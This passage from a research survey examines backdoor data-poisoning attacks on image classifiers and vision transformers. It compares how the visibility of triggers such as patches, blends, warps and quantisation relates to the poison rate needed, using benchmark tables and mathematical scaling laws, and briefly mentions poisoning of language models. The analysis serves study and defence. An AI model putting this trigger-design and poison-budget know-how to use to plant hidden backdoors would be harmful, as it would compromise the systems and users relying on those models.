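From the failures at 1%, they concluded that a model needs more information to remember a trigger that is stealthy enough. But Poison Ink exceeded 90% at the same poison rate when the attacker also controlled the training and put poisoned pictures into every batch, the small group of examples that a network processes in one training step. Training the model on triggered pictures first and clean ones afterwards also raised it above 90%. The trigger was equally faint in all these runs. Five hundred pictures can therefore contain enough information to plant the backdoor, but ordinary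 training on shuffled data did not pick it up.

Success also depended on what the attacker hid. When Zhang and colleagues used the same hiding network to embed one fixed image instead of the coloured edges, success fell from 99.9% to 13.4% at a poison rate of 10%. LSB failed on CIFAR-10 even at that poison rate, but it reached 97.3% success on untouched pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, which were 224 pixels wide instead of 32. The ImageNet experiment also had about two and a half times as many poisoned pictures, so it does not isolate the reason for the difference, but it shows that a network can learn such a faint trigger.

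The same study reports that a sample-specific trigger of the SSBA type fails on CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues got this type of trigger to work in 2023 on CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 128 × 128 pixels and on Tiny-ImageNet pictures enlarged to 224 × 224. They compared it with the patch and the warp on four networks, at four poison rates from 0.5% to 2%, and repeated every experiment five times. The attacker again controlled only the data.

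At a 2% poison rate, the best success rates were 99% for the patch, 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%. Abad and colleagues concluded that faint triggers may be of little use to an attacker who can alter only a small part of the data.

Abad and colleagues' training method probably made the gap larger. They used transfer learning, which starts from a trained network and adjusts only part of it for a new task. In three of the four networks, they kept almost everything except the final layer fixed. Such a network cannot learn new features to detect a slight warp, so it relies on those it already learned from ordinary photographs. Those features are more likely to pick up a high-contrast square than a slight warp. Abad and colleagues found that backdoors are easier to plant when training starts from scratch or adjusts more layers.

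The patch's 99% success rate was also a favourable case, as many other combinations of size, colour and position failed. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned, a black patch in the bottom right corner succeeded about 40% of the time on a ResNet when its side was 6% of the picture's width, and more than 90% of the time when it was 8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, patches in the corners mostly had a success rate near 0%, while patches in the middle worked. On handwritten digits, black patches in the corners were very hard to see, but they did badly because the corners are already black and the patches left the picture practically unchanged.

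### Four triggers on the same network

The newest comparison is the October 2026 benchmark by Tajalli and colleagues, whose visibility measurements appeared earlier. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image classifier with residual connections, from scratch for 200 epochs on each of four datasets. One of these, Imagenette, has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, with images reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. The table gives the attack success rates for the four triggers, ordered from largest to smallest mean squared error on CIFAR-10.

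| Dataset | Poison rate | Blend | BadNets patch | WaNet warp | BppAttack quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% (2% for WaNet and BppAttack) | 94.8% | 100% | 95.3% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 99.8% | 100% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3% | 88.6% | 99.8% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.3% | 84.2% | 94.0% | 87.9% | 4.7% |
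| Tiny-ImageNet | 5% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| Imagenette | 0.3% | 73.5% | 86.7% | 61.0% | 1.0% |
| Imagenette | 5% | 98.9% | 100% | 97.2% | 73.6% |

At 5%, visibility made almost no difference. Every success rate was above 97% except BppAttack's 73.6% on Imagenette. At 0.3%, the patch had the highest success rate on every dataset and BppAttack, by far the faintest trigger, had the lowest. BppAttack did not work at all on Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, and it came last on CIFAR-10 even though Tajalli and colleagues gave it almost seven times as many poisoned pictures as the patch or the blend.

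The trade-off holds less well between the extremes. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, WaNet beat the blend by 3 to 4 percentage points at 0.3%, although the blend's mean squared error was about nine times as large on CIFAR-100 and four times as large on Tiny-ImageNet. The more visible blend won only on Imagenette, by 12.5 points. The patch beat the blend everywhere, although the patch's mean squared error was smaller. How widely a trigger spreads its change over the picture may matter as much as the size of the change.

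These differences of a few points could be due to chance, because Tajalli and colleagues trained each of these models only once. When they retrained four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate with different random starting points, the success rates of the patch, the blend and BppAttack varied by less than half a percentage point, but WaNet's ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. If WaNet varies that much with 2,500 poisoned pictures, a lead of 3 points with 150 is weak evidence of a real difference. BppAttack's drop from above 98% to below 5% on Tiny-ImageNet is much harder to explain by chance.

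The datasets also differ in how many pictures a poison rate of 0.3% amounts to: 150 in CIFAR-100, 300 in Tiny-ImageNet and only about 28 in Imagenette, which has roughly 9,500 training pictures. Having so few poisoned pictures may explain why all four triggers did worst on Imagenette, but the number of poisoned pictures does not explain BppAttack's results elsewhere. That trigger reached 88.0% with 150 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-100, 69.5% with 1,000 in CIFAR-10 and 4.7% with 300 in Tiny-ImageNet, though its PSNR is practically the same on all of them. Something about the dataset evidently affects how easily a network learns this trigger, apart from its faintness and the amount of poison.

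Attack success also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10 at 5%, BppAttack's success dropped from 99.8% on the ResNet18 to 59.5% on a VGG16, while the patch, the blend and WaNet all stayed above 99% on the VGG16. On a vision transformer, both WaNet and BppAttack mostly failed.

### What else differs between the triggers

WaNet and BppAttack assume that the attacker controls the training, so Tajalli and colleagues added the poisoned examples for these two attacks batch by batch during training. If the attacker picks different pictures in every epoch, the trigger ends up on a much larger share of the training pictures than the poison rate. The two faintest triggers therefore had an advantage, but BppAttack still came last.

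WaNet gives a rough idea of how much controlling the training helps. It failed completely when Zhang and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 without touching the training, and reached 91.7% when Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-100 and controlled the training. The networks and datasets also differed, so control of the training may not explain the whole gap. But Poison Ink improved by a similar amount when only the training changed. Comparing a patch that any data contributor could plant with a warp that needs a dishonest trainer will therefore tend to understate how much low visibility hinders learning.

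WaNet's "noise" mode makes the trigger harder to learn by adding pictures with disturbed warps and correct labels. Telling the chosen warp from the disturbed ones is harder than responding to any warped picture, so a network would probably need more examples even if the warp were easy to see. When WaNet needs more poisoned pictures than a patch trigger does, these extra pictures may explain some of the difference.

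Altered pictures that keep their correct labels also make the poison rate ambiguous. The standard recipe uses two of them for every poisoned picture, so an attacker who gives 1% of the pictures the chosen warp and the target label alters 3% in all. Studies usually report only the 1%. The extra pictures arouse less suspicion because their labels are correct, but a fair count of what the attacker has to slip into the dataset would include them.

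Finally, WaNet can reduce the model's benign accuracy, which neither the poison rate nor the success rate reflects. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet18 had a benign accuracy of 73.3% without a backdoor. With WaNet it had 66.6% at a 0.3% poison rate and 66.8% at 5%, while with the blend, the patch and BppAttack it stayed within a percentage point of the original. Since the drop was nearly the same at both poison rates, it probably comes from the way WaNet trains the model rather than the number of poisoned pictures. On Imagenette at 0.3%, WaNet reduced benign accuracy from 87.7% to 79.1%.

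On CIFAR-100, WaNet's attack success was 3 points higher than the blend's, but its benign accuracy was about 7 points lower, a loss that a customer might notice. WaNet also had higher attack success on Tiny-ImageNet, with practically the same benign accuracy as the blend. That makes Tiny-ImageNet the more convincing exception, although the doubt about single runs still applies.

### Training time

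There is much less evidence that faint triggers take more epochs to learn. The main source is a set of loss curves that Li, Koren and colleagues plotted in 2021 for nine attacks. The loss for six of them fell almost to zero within two epochs. The three slower attacks were SIG, FC and LBA. FC and LBA target the network's internal features instead of a simple pattern of pixels.

In these curves, the more visible triggers were not always learned faster. SIG was among the triggers learned slowly, although it is easy to see. Zhang and colleagues measured it at 25 decibels, and it fooled none of their volunteers. The blend is about as easy to see and was among those learned quickly. SIG is also a clean-label attack, which may have slowed learning for reasons unrelated to visibility. The nine attacks did not include the turned-down patch, the warp, the quantisation or SSBA.

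Li, Koren and colleagues conclude that networks learn strong attacks quickly. This fits FC, which was slow to learn and had the lowest success rate, 88.5%. It fits SIG and LBA less well, because they were also slow to learn but reached 99.5% and 99.1%, less than a percentage point below the fast attack DFST at 99.8%.

A trigger that varies from picture to picture is often also faint, but the variation does not necessarily make it hard to learn. The study's "Dynamic" attack used the Input-Aware trigger, which is sample-specific but often highly visible. It was among the six fast attacks, reached 100% success, and could succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. Variation alone is therefore not enough to explain cases where SSBA or WaNet needs more data than a patch.

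A delay is also hard to detect at a poison rate of 10%, which Li, Koren and colleagues used throughout. In the experiments above, most triggers that failed at 1% or less worked well by 5% or 10%. Even Poison Ink was learned quickly at 10%. When Zhang and colleagues planted it in a network that they had already trained, its success rate approached 100% after 16 epochs. None of these studies measured how many epochs a network took to learn faint and bright versions of the same trigger at a low poison rate, where a difference would be most likely to appear.

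Cinà and colleagues found that a trigger's size and visibility affect how fast a model learns to connect it with the target class. Much of their evidence comes from simple two-class classifiers, such as aeroplanes versus frogs, with 1,500 training pictures for each pair. They also fine-tuned two larger networks on Imagenette. Their measure of speed does not involve epochs, so although the result supports the claim that less visible triggers need more poisoned data, it does not show whether they also need longer training.

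## Whether low visibility itself makes a trigger hard to learn

In most of the experiments so far, the faintest triggers needed more poisoned examples than conspicuous ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute this to stealth, which they argue imposes an extra constraint that "decreases the signal to be learned", so the attacker has to poison more of the data. Their argument assumes that hiding a trigger from people weakens its signal to the network, and that a network needs more examples to learn a weaker signal.

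The second premise is true almost by definition if "signal" means whatever helps the network learn. The first is an empirical claim that people and networks rely on the same evidence. It holds when an attacker makes a single trigger fainter, as Turner and colleagues did with their corner pattern, but it may fail when comparing two different triggers. A trigger that is hard to see yet easy to learn would be a counterexample. If a conspicuous trigger were hard to learn, the premise could still be true, but something other than low visibility would be making that trigger hard to learn, and it might do the same to faint triggers.

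### Five backdoors on one dataset

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured the resistance points of five backdoors on CIFAR-10, using the same type of network for each. The last column gives the resistance points under their backdoor-resistant training settings.

| Backdoor | Resistance point | Poisoned pictures | With resistant settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fixed pattern (5% of the values) | 0.006% | 3 | 0.032% |
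| Optimised pattern with correct labels | 0.018% | 9 | 0.066% |
| Target label that depends on the picture's true class | 0.053% | 27 | 0.143% |
| Single pixel | 0.194% | 97 | 0.588% |
| Patch that moves and changes size | 0.256% | 128 | 0.776% |

The single pixel needed about 32 times as many pictures as the large pattern, which fits the argument that low visibility itself makes a trigger hard to learn. But a single pixel is hard to see because it is small, not because it is faint, so the result provides little evidence about low contrast.

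The optimised pattern is a weak counterexample. It needed only nine pictures, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count it among the stealthy attacks, but it is a clean-label attack and its stealth lies mainly in the labels. They allowed the pattern to change each pixel value by up to 32 levels out of 255, so a value of 120 could become anything from 88 to 152. If every value moves by the full amount, the PSNR is 20 × log₁₀(255/32), or about 18 decibels, which is worse than the 21 decibels of the plainly visible blend. The real pattern probably comes close to that, since Tajalli and colleagues measured 24.2 decibels for the same attack with a limit of 16 levels, where the lowest possible value is about 24.1.

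The moving patch is easy to see in each picture, yet it needed more poisoned pictures than the single pixel. With a fixed trigger, the network can learn from the same pixels in every poisoned picture. When the patch moves and changes size, each picture shows it at only one position and size, but the network has to learn to detect it at the others too. Consistency across examples seems to matter as well as visibility. The comparison would be cleaner with the same patch held still, because the moving patch probably also covers less of the picture than the large pattern does.

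### A conspicuous patch with conflicting labels

Adap-Patch is another conspicuous trigger that can fail. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed it in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* to make the network's internal features for poisoned pictures resemble those for ordinary ones. Each altered training picture gets one of four patches at 20–50% opacity. A third of these pictures get the target label, and the rest keep their correct labels. To attack the trained model, the researchers add two fully opaque patches to the same picture.

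Qi and colleagues reached 97.5% success on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images and 300 correctly labelled ones. Tajalli and colleagues reached 92.2% at a poison rate of 0.3%, but only 30.1% at 5%. Success at 5% was also low on two other networks (28.7% and 23.4%), so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. The test patches were opaque, with a PSNR of 18.2 decibels, so faintness at test time cannot explain the low success at 5%.

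The labels might explain the low success rate. If Tajalli and colleagues kept the original proportions, two out of three triggered training pictures had correct labels. A network that learned these proportions accurately would usually predict the picture's true class, and more altered pictures would give it more chance to learn them. The low success rate would then reflect what the network learned about the patches rather than a failure to detect them. This explanation is incomplete because success rose with the poison rate on the other three datasets, for example from 3.0% to 66.7% on CIFAR-100.

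A second experiment by Qi and colleagues isolates the effect of the labels by keeping the trigger equally visible throughout. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger, always with 150 mislabelled pictures, and varied the number of triggered pictures with correct labels. The attack succeeded 89.0% of the time with no correctly labelled triggered pictures, 76.5% with 150, and 56.5% with 450.

### Faint triggers that networks learned easily

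Qi and colleagues also compared ordinary attacks, again with 150 poisoned pictures (0.3% of CIFAR-10) and an attacker who controlled only the data. Averaged over three training runs, the patch reached 99.9%, the sample-specific SSBA trigger 95.3% and the blend 89.0%. With 300 pictures, SSBA still beat the blend, by 98.7% to 95.3%. So a trigger designed to be invisible needed no more poison than the easily seen blend. WaNet's small lead over the blend on two datasets is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

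This result is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' tests, where an SSBA-type trigger failed, and Abad and colleagues', where one worked poorly at low poison rates. Abad and colleagues kept most of each network fixed, which explains some of the difference. The encoder may explain more, because how well it hides its string in a 32 × 32 picture can vary. The version Qi and colleagues used may have been stronger than the others.

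They also found that some visible triggers are hard to learn. When the attacker did not control the training, the warp needed a poison rate of 2% to work, but so did the wave pattern SIG and an artificial reflection, which are both easy to see. Both are normally clean-label attacks, and the correct labels may be why they need so many poisoned examples.

The faintest successful trigger comes from an attacker with much more control. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tests backdoors in prompt-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Prompt tuning trains a small addition to the finished model. One attack adjusts the trigger and this addition together, and changes no pixel value by more than 4 levels out of 255. Averaged over ten datasets, it succeeded on 99.0% of pictures from the classes used in tuning. A blended trigger whose largest change was at least ten times as big succeeded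 on 99.7%.

A third trigger in the same study could change values by up to 8 levels, but only in about 3% of the pixels, and it averaged 66.3%. Its largest change is twice that of the optimised trigger, but its mean squared error is about eight times smaller if both use their full allowance. This supports the idea that weaker triggers are harder to learn, if strength means the change over the whole picture. The comparison with the blend shows how much a well-chosen pattern can make up for a smaller change.

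### The same triggers on a transformer

Tajalli and colleagues trained three networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, using the same attacks at a 5% poison rate. ResNet18 and VGG16 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the picture. ViT-Small is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square tiles and learns how they relate. The table also includes Grond, a clean-label attack with an optimised, low-amplitude trigger. For Grond, a 5% poison rate means poisoning half of the target class.

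| Trigger | PSNR (decibels) | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 21.0 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| BadNets patch | 25.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grond | 30.7 | 92.9% | 85.0% | 100% |
| WaNet warp | 31.5 | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack quantisation | 40.5 | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |

BppAttack's 3.5% on the transformer is close to what the model's ordinary mistakes would produce, but on the ResNet18 BppAttack beat Grond by 7 points. Only the networks differed, so how easily a trigger is learned depends on the kind of model, even though its visibility to a person does not.

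The transformer also learned the ordinary task less well. Without a backdoor, its accuracy was 80.6%, against 94.7% for the ResNet18. It may have been too poorly trained to pick up subtle patterns, but that does not explain why it learned Grond's trigger perfectly, since that trigger is about as faint as WaNet's warp by PSNR. Grond also interferes with the training, as WaNet and BppAttack do, though in a different way. The transformer missed WaNet's displacement of pixels and BppAttack's rounding of colours, perhaps because both show up mainly in fine local detail.

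A better-trained model can learn a warp. WaNet averaged 92.5% in the *CLIP-Inspector* experiments, even though prompt tuning changes only a small part of the system. The poison rate there was also twice as high, because the attacker put the warp and the target label on 10% of the training pictures.

Conspicuous triggers can also fail on vision transformers when the poison rate is low. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that the BadNets patch did not work at a poison rate of 1% on the two smaller of three vision transformers already trained on clean data, so the researchers had to raise the rate to 10%. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) covers both patches and faint triggers on a larger transformer, and some of its models reached only about 40–70% success at 1%.

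### Triggers as strong features

The causal argument needs a measure of signal that does not depend on human eyesight. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, supply one by treating a trigger as one more feature of the data, like cat ears or grass. They write g(k) for the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k of the training examples have it. The output is a margin: the score the model gives to the example's label, minus the highest score it gives to any other label. The feature's strength is what one more example adds:

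s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The function g resembles the curve that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use to find the resistance point, but it gives a margin instead of the success rate. The strength is the slope of g. If p poisoned examples raise the margin by R in total, the average strength is R/p. A backdoor that works with three poisoned pictures must therefore be much stronger, on average, than one that needs 128 for the same effect.

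Khaddaj and colleagues assume that a working trigger is stronger than any other equally common feature in the dataset. To check this, they trained 100,000 small networks in each of eight settings, each on a random half of a poisoned CIFAR-10. The assumption held in seven settings. In the eighth, a dirty-label attack with 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked very well but its measured strength was close to zero. Each random half already contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference. When they trained on random samples of 30% instead, the strength reappeared.

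The experiments used a black pixel, a 3 × 3 black square and a three-part pattern, so they do not show how strong a faint trigger can be. Strength also does not explain learning, because it is a measure of learning. But it makes the first premise testable, since someone could measure the strength of many triggers and see whether visibility predicts it.

In one demonstration that does bear on the premise, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone. The trained classifier then leaned towards "cat" whenever a picture from another class contained a hat. The hat is easy to see, but a cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label, so an attacker can avoid suspicion without making the trigger fainter.

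### Four possible causes

The evidence suggests that at least four things make a trigger hard to learn, and low visibility sometimes occurs with some of them.

A trigger may be weak compared with the natural variation between pictures. Nothing in the clean digit pictures looked like Gu and colleagues' bright corner pixel. CIFAR-10 pictures may have sky, grass or fur in the corner, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed about 97 pictures to teach a network a single-pixel trigger on that dataset. The two experiments differ in other ways, but *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds the same tendency in a mathematical model, where attacks work best along directions in which clean data vary little. PSNR does not account for this variation because it depends only on the size of the change.

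Inconsistency is a separate problem from low visibility. The moving patch looks different from picture to picture, and the blend with mixed labels doesn't always indicate the same class. However, the pixel changes can differ between pictures without making the trigger harder to learn if the network can detect something that stays the same. WaNet always uses the same warp as its trigger. Nguyen and Tran found that their networks responded to that warp almost every time but classified randomly warped pictures about as accurately as clean ones, so the networks had evidently learned something specific to it.

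Genuine class features can also compete with the trigger, especially in clean-label attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues ran such attacks with and without Turner and colleagues' adversarial perturbation, which weakens those features. They measured the model's accuracy on triggered pictures, which falls as the attack succeeds. When they poisoned 5% of the pictures, probably of those in the target class, accuracy was 41.9% with the perturbation and 71.7% without it. Poisoning 10% without the perturbation lowered accuracy only to 52.1%. If the runs used the same trigger, weakening the class features helped the attack more than doubling the number of poisoned pictures.

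The last cause is a poor fit between the trigger and the architecture, as with the warp on ViT-Small. Any of several causes could explain why WaNet needs more poisoned pictures. It is fainter than a fixed patch, it changes different pixels in each picture, it is trained alongside correctly labelled pictures with disturbed warps, and it suits some networks badly. The clearest evidence on faintness alone still comes from Turner and colleagues' corner pattern, where making the trigger fainter mattered only when there were few poisoned pictures.

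### What simplicity bias predicts

Neural networks tend to learn simple predictive patterns before complicated ones, which *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) calls simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a stronger form of this bias, in which networks ignore the complicated pattern altogether. In one experiment, each training picture combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. The networks relied only on the digit, although they could learn the photograph's harder features.

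Simplicity in this sense is different from visibility. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) finds that when several cues in a training set predict the label equally well, networks prefer colour to orientation, even though a person can easily see both.

Simplicity bias predicts that a network will quickly learn a backdoor trigger that is a fixed pattern in a fixed place, because a weighted sum of pixel values can detect it. This should hold for a faint pattern spread over the whole picture as well as for a bright patch, as long as ordinary pictures rarely resemble the trigger. A patch whose position and size vary from picture to picture requires a more complicated detector, so the network should take longer or need more examples to learn it. Both predictions fit the resistance points.

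BppAttack fits too, but only if simplicity refers to the function needed to detect the trigger. Rounding a value to one of 32 levels takes one line of code, but a detector that looks at one value at a time has to respond near each level and not between them, so its output must rise and fall 32 times between black and white. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* cites work by Rahaman and others showing that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. That would make the quantisation hard to learn for a reason unrelated to human eyesight, though nobody has tested this explanation on BppAttack directly.

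Clean-label attacks show that a network doesn't always prefer the simplest feature. A bright square is surely simpler than the shape of a dog, yet these attacks hardly worked for Turner and colleagues until they perturbed the pictures. One difference from the experiments on simplicity bias is that the simple feature there was present in every example, whereas a trigger appears in only some pictures of the target class.

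Simplicity is also difficult to define independently of learning. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work had no general, rigorous definition of "feature" and therefore relied on partly artificial datasets. Without a definition, researchers may call a trigger simple because a network learned it quickly, but then its simplicity can't explain why the network learned it quickly.

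What counts as simple also depends on the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) repeats the experiment with digits and photographs, changing only the activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input. Networks with the standard function relied mostly on the digits, but functions fitted for the purpose could shift that reliance towards either half of the picture. If changing the activation function alone can alter which features a network relies on, the different results for BppAttack on ResNet18 and ViT-Small are less surprising.

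## Mathematical models of trigger strength and poison rate

Researchers have rarely made one trigger fainter while keeping everything else fixed. This is easy in a mathematical model, where the designer chooses the data, the trigger and the learning rule. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) uses such a model to calculate the budget curve, the smallest trigger strength that reaches a given attack success rate at each poison rate. In their model, halving a trigger's strength takes four times as much poison if the classifier is linear, and 16 times as much if it can learn a feature that detects the trigger.

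### Two classes and a shifted minority

Each input x is a list of numbers, such as pixel values. Inputs labelled +1 (the source class) follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution centred at μ, and inputs labelled −1 (the target class) follow one centred at −μ. A covariance matrix Σ describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source class, adds αv to each of these inputs and changes their labels to −1. The vector v has length 1 and gives the trigger's direction, and α is the trigger strength. The poison rate π is a fraction of the source class only, so a π of 1% means poisoning 0.5% of the dataset.

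Because v has length 1, α² is the sum of the squared changes to the input. Halving α therefore divides the mean squared error by four and raises the PSNR by about 6 decibels.

Two numbers describe the geometry:

S = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) and T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

S is the distance from a class centre to the midpoint between the classes, measured in standard deviations of the scatter. T converts the trigger's strength α into the same units, so the trigger moves an input by A = αT standard deviations. Seddik and Seddik derive their scaling laws for triggers that are perpendicular, in these units, to the line between the class centres. Such a trigger does not affect the output of a model without a backdoor.

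Only two coordinates then matter. The coordinate s runs along the line between the classes, and t runs along the trigger. Clean source inputs lie around s = S and t = 0, clean target inputs around s = −S and t = 0, and poisoned inputs around s = S and t = A. Within each group, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1.

### The linear case

A linear classifier computes f = w_s s + w_t t + c and picks the class by the sign of f. Seddik and Seddik train it by least squares, which minimises the average of (f − y)², where y is the label. Without poison, training gives w_s = S/(1 + S²) and w_t = c = 0, so a typical source input gets an output of S²/(1 + S²).

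Poisoned inputs look like source inputs apart from the trigger, but their label is −1. The clean model is therefore wrong about them by an average of

K = 1 + S²/(1 + S²) = (1 + 2S²)/(1 + S²)

Training can correct this error by giving the trigger coordinate some weight. At the minimum of the loss, nudging w_t in either direction no longer helps. For small π, this condition is

w_t × (1 + πA²/2) = −K × πA/2

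The right-hand side is the pull of the poisoned inputs: their share of the dataset (π/2), times their distance along the trigger (A), times the error. The bracket on the left is the average of t², to which ordinary scatter contributes 1 and the poisoned inputs contribute πA²/2. Solving for w_t and multiplying by A gives the trigger's effect on the output:

w_t A = −K × πA²/(2 + πA²)

The last fraction is the part of the error that training corrects. It depends on the poison rate and the trigger strength only through πA², or πα²T². An attacker who wants to keep the success rate constant must therefore keep πα² constant, which means

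α ∝ π^(−1/2)

Dividing the effect by the spread of the output gives the attack success rate. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z,

success = Φ(−S + (1 + 2S²)/S × πA²/(2 + πA²))

This cannot exceed Φ((1 + S²)/S) however large the trigger is, because some source inputs are so far inside their own class that the trigger does not outweigh their ordinary features.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) finds a curve of the same shape in kernel regression, which can represent curved boundaries but uses fixed features. The effect of m near-identical poisoned examples is proportional to m/(c + km), where k is a constant and c grows with the size of the dataset. The effect rises in proportion to m at first and then levels off.

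### A neuron that learns the trigger

Seddik and Seddik then add one curved term to the classifier:

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c

The direction u is the feature the neuron detects, and β is how strongly it responds. If u lines up with the trigger, uᵀx equals t. The square of t is about 1 for an ordinary input and about A² for a triggered one, so it separates the two groups much better than t does.

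The earlier calculation works again with (t² − 1)/2 in place of t. This quantity averages zero over clean inputs, has a variance of 1/2, and is close to A²/2 for poisoned inputs when A is large. The condition for the best β is then

β × (1/2 + πA⁴/8) = −K × πA²/4

and the detector's effect on a triggered input is

(β/2)A² = −K × πA⁴/(4 + πA⁴)

The attacker now has to keep πα⁴ constant, so

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

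The fourth power arises because doubling the trigger's strength quadruples the squared feature and, while poison is scarce, also quadruples the weight that training gives that feature. Without poison, β is zero, so the detector exists only because of the attack. The detector responds to large positive or negative values of t, so subtracting the trigger from an input should work about as well as adding it.

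This derivation assumes that u is already aligned with the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained u with the rest of the network, in an example with 10% of the source class poisoned, it reached between 64% and 95% of the best possible alignment. That is enough, because the fourth-power law applies once the alignment exceeds roughly π^(1/4), which is 32% at a poison rate of 1% and 10% at a rate of 0.01%. A random direction among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture typically has an alignment of 1/√3072, or about 2%, so a network that keeps its initial random features behaves like the linear classifier.

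This fits Abad and colleagues' finding that backdoors are easier to plant when training adjusts more layers. The match is only approximate, because their fixed features came from earlier training on photographs and were not random.

### A worked example

Take S = 1.5, T = 1 and a target of 90% success. The classifier's benign accuracy is Φ(1.5), or 93.3%, and the highest possible attack success rate at low poison rates is Φ(3.25/1.5), or 98.5%. For 90% success, the argument of Φ must be 1.282, so training has to correct this fraction of the error:

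κ = S(S + 1.282)/(1 + 2S²) = 1.5 × 2.782/5.5 = 0.759

In the linear case, πα²/(2 + πα²) = 0.759 gives πα² = 6.29. With feature learning, πα⁴/(4 + πα⁴) = 0.759 gives πα⁴ = 12.57. The strengths follow directly:

| Poison rate (share of the source class) | α, linear | α, feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 79.3 | 10.6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

If the poison rate falls to a hundredth of its value, an attacker facing a linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong as before, while an attacker facing a feature learner needs one only about three times as strong. The ratio between the two columns grows from 4 to 13.

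The feature-learning column somewhat underestimates the trigger strength needed. Seddik and Seddik also give exact formulas, which predict a success rate of only about 80% for a trigger with α = 6.0 at a poison rate of 1%. Reaching 90% takes a strength of about 7.7. The simple law omits scatter along the trigger, which squaring magnifies. For example, triggered inputs with t between 4 and 8 have squares between 16 and 64. At a poison rate of 0.01% the error is small, and α = 18.8 gives about 89% success. The linear formula is already accurate at 1%.

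Reading the laws in the other direction gives the price of making a trigger fainter:

π = 6.29/α² (linear) and π = 12.57/α⁴ (feature learning)

Halving α multiplies the required poison by 4 in a linear model and by 16 in a feature learner. For example, a feature learner needs 0.01% of the class to be poisoned when the trigger strength is 18.8, and 0.16% when it is 9.4. Seddik and Seddik emphasise that feature learning makes a network easier to attack, which is true at every poison rate in the table. But their equations also imply that making the trigger less visible requires a larger proportional increase in poison for a feature learner than for a linear model.

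They suggest that the flatter budget curve could explain Souly and colleagues' finding that language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. The curve matches that finding less closely than it seems to, because in both formulas a fixed trigger needs a fixed poison rate, so the number of poisoned examples still grows in proportion to the dataset.

### Training triggers that are too strong

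Both laws assume the attacker uses the same trigger strength in training and at test time. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* holds the test trigger fixed and varies only the training trigger. As the training trigger gets stronger, attack success rises, peaks at a finite strength, and then falls.

The paper studies linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, using Gaussian data with about as many dimensions as training examples. It counts the poison rate over the whole dataset, as φ, which equals π/2. For least squares, the weight on the trigger direction has the form

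h(α) = aα/(B + Cα²)

where a, B and C do not depend on α. The top grows with α and the bottom with α², so the weight is largest at α* = √(B/C). Written out, the peak is

α*² = (1 + τg_μ)/(τφ g_v (1 + τ(1 − φ)g_μ))

with g_μ = μᵀRμ, g_v = vᵀRv and R = (λI + τΣ)⁻¹. Here λ is the strength of the penalty, I is the identity matrix, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that corrects for having few examples per dimension. With plenty of data and almost no penalty, τ is 1, g_μ becomes S² and g_v becomes T². At low poison rates the formula then shrinks to

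α* ≈ √(2/π)/T

The weight w_t in Seddik and Seddik's linear model is also largest at this point. In the worked example with 1% poison, α* is about 14.1.

The peak exists because training has to fit a label, and a strong trigger lets it do so with a small weight. The product of weight and strength must reach a certain size to bring a poisoned input's output near −1, so once the trigger is strong, doubling its strength roughly halves the weight. A test trigger of fixed strength then has less effect. Logistic regression, a linear method closer to how networks train, has a similar peak for a slightly different reason. Once the model classifies an example confidently, that example has little further effect on the weights. For large α, the weight falls at least as fast as (log α)/α.

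The two papers agree once the test strength is taken into account. The next table uses Seddik and Seddik's exact linear formulas for the worked example at 1% poison:

| Training strength | Size of the trigger weight | Success, test strength fixed at 25 | Success, test strength equal to training strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.037 | 71% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.056 | 94% | 40% |
| 14.1 | 0.059 | 96% | 63% |
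| 25 | 0.051 | 90% | 90% |
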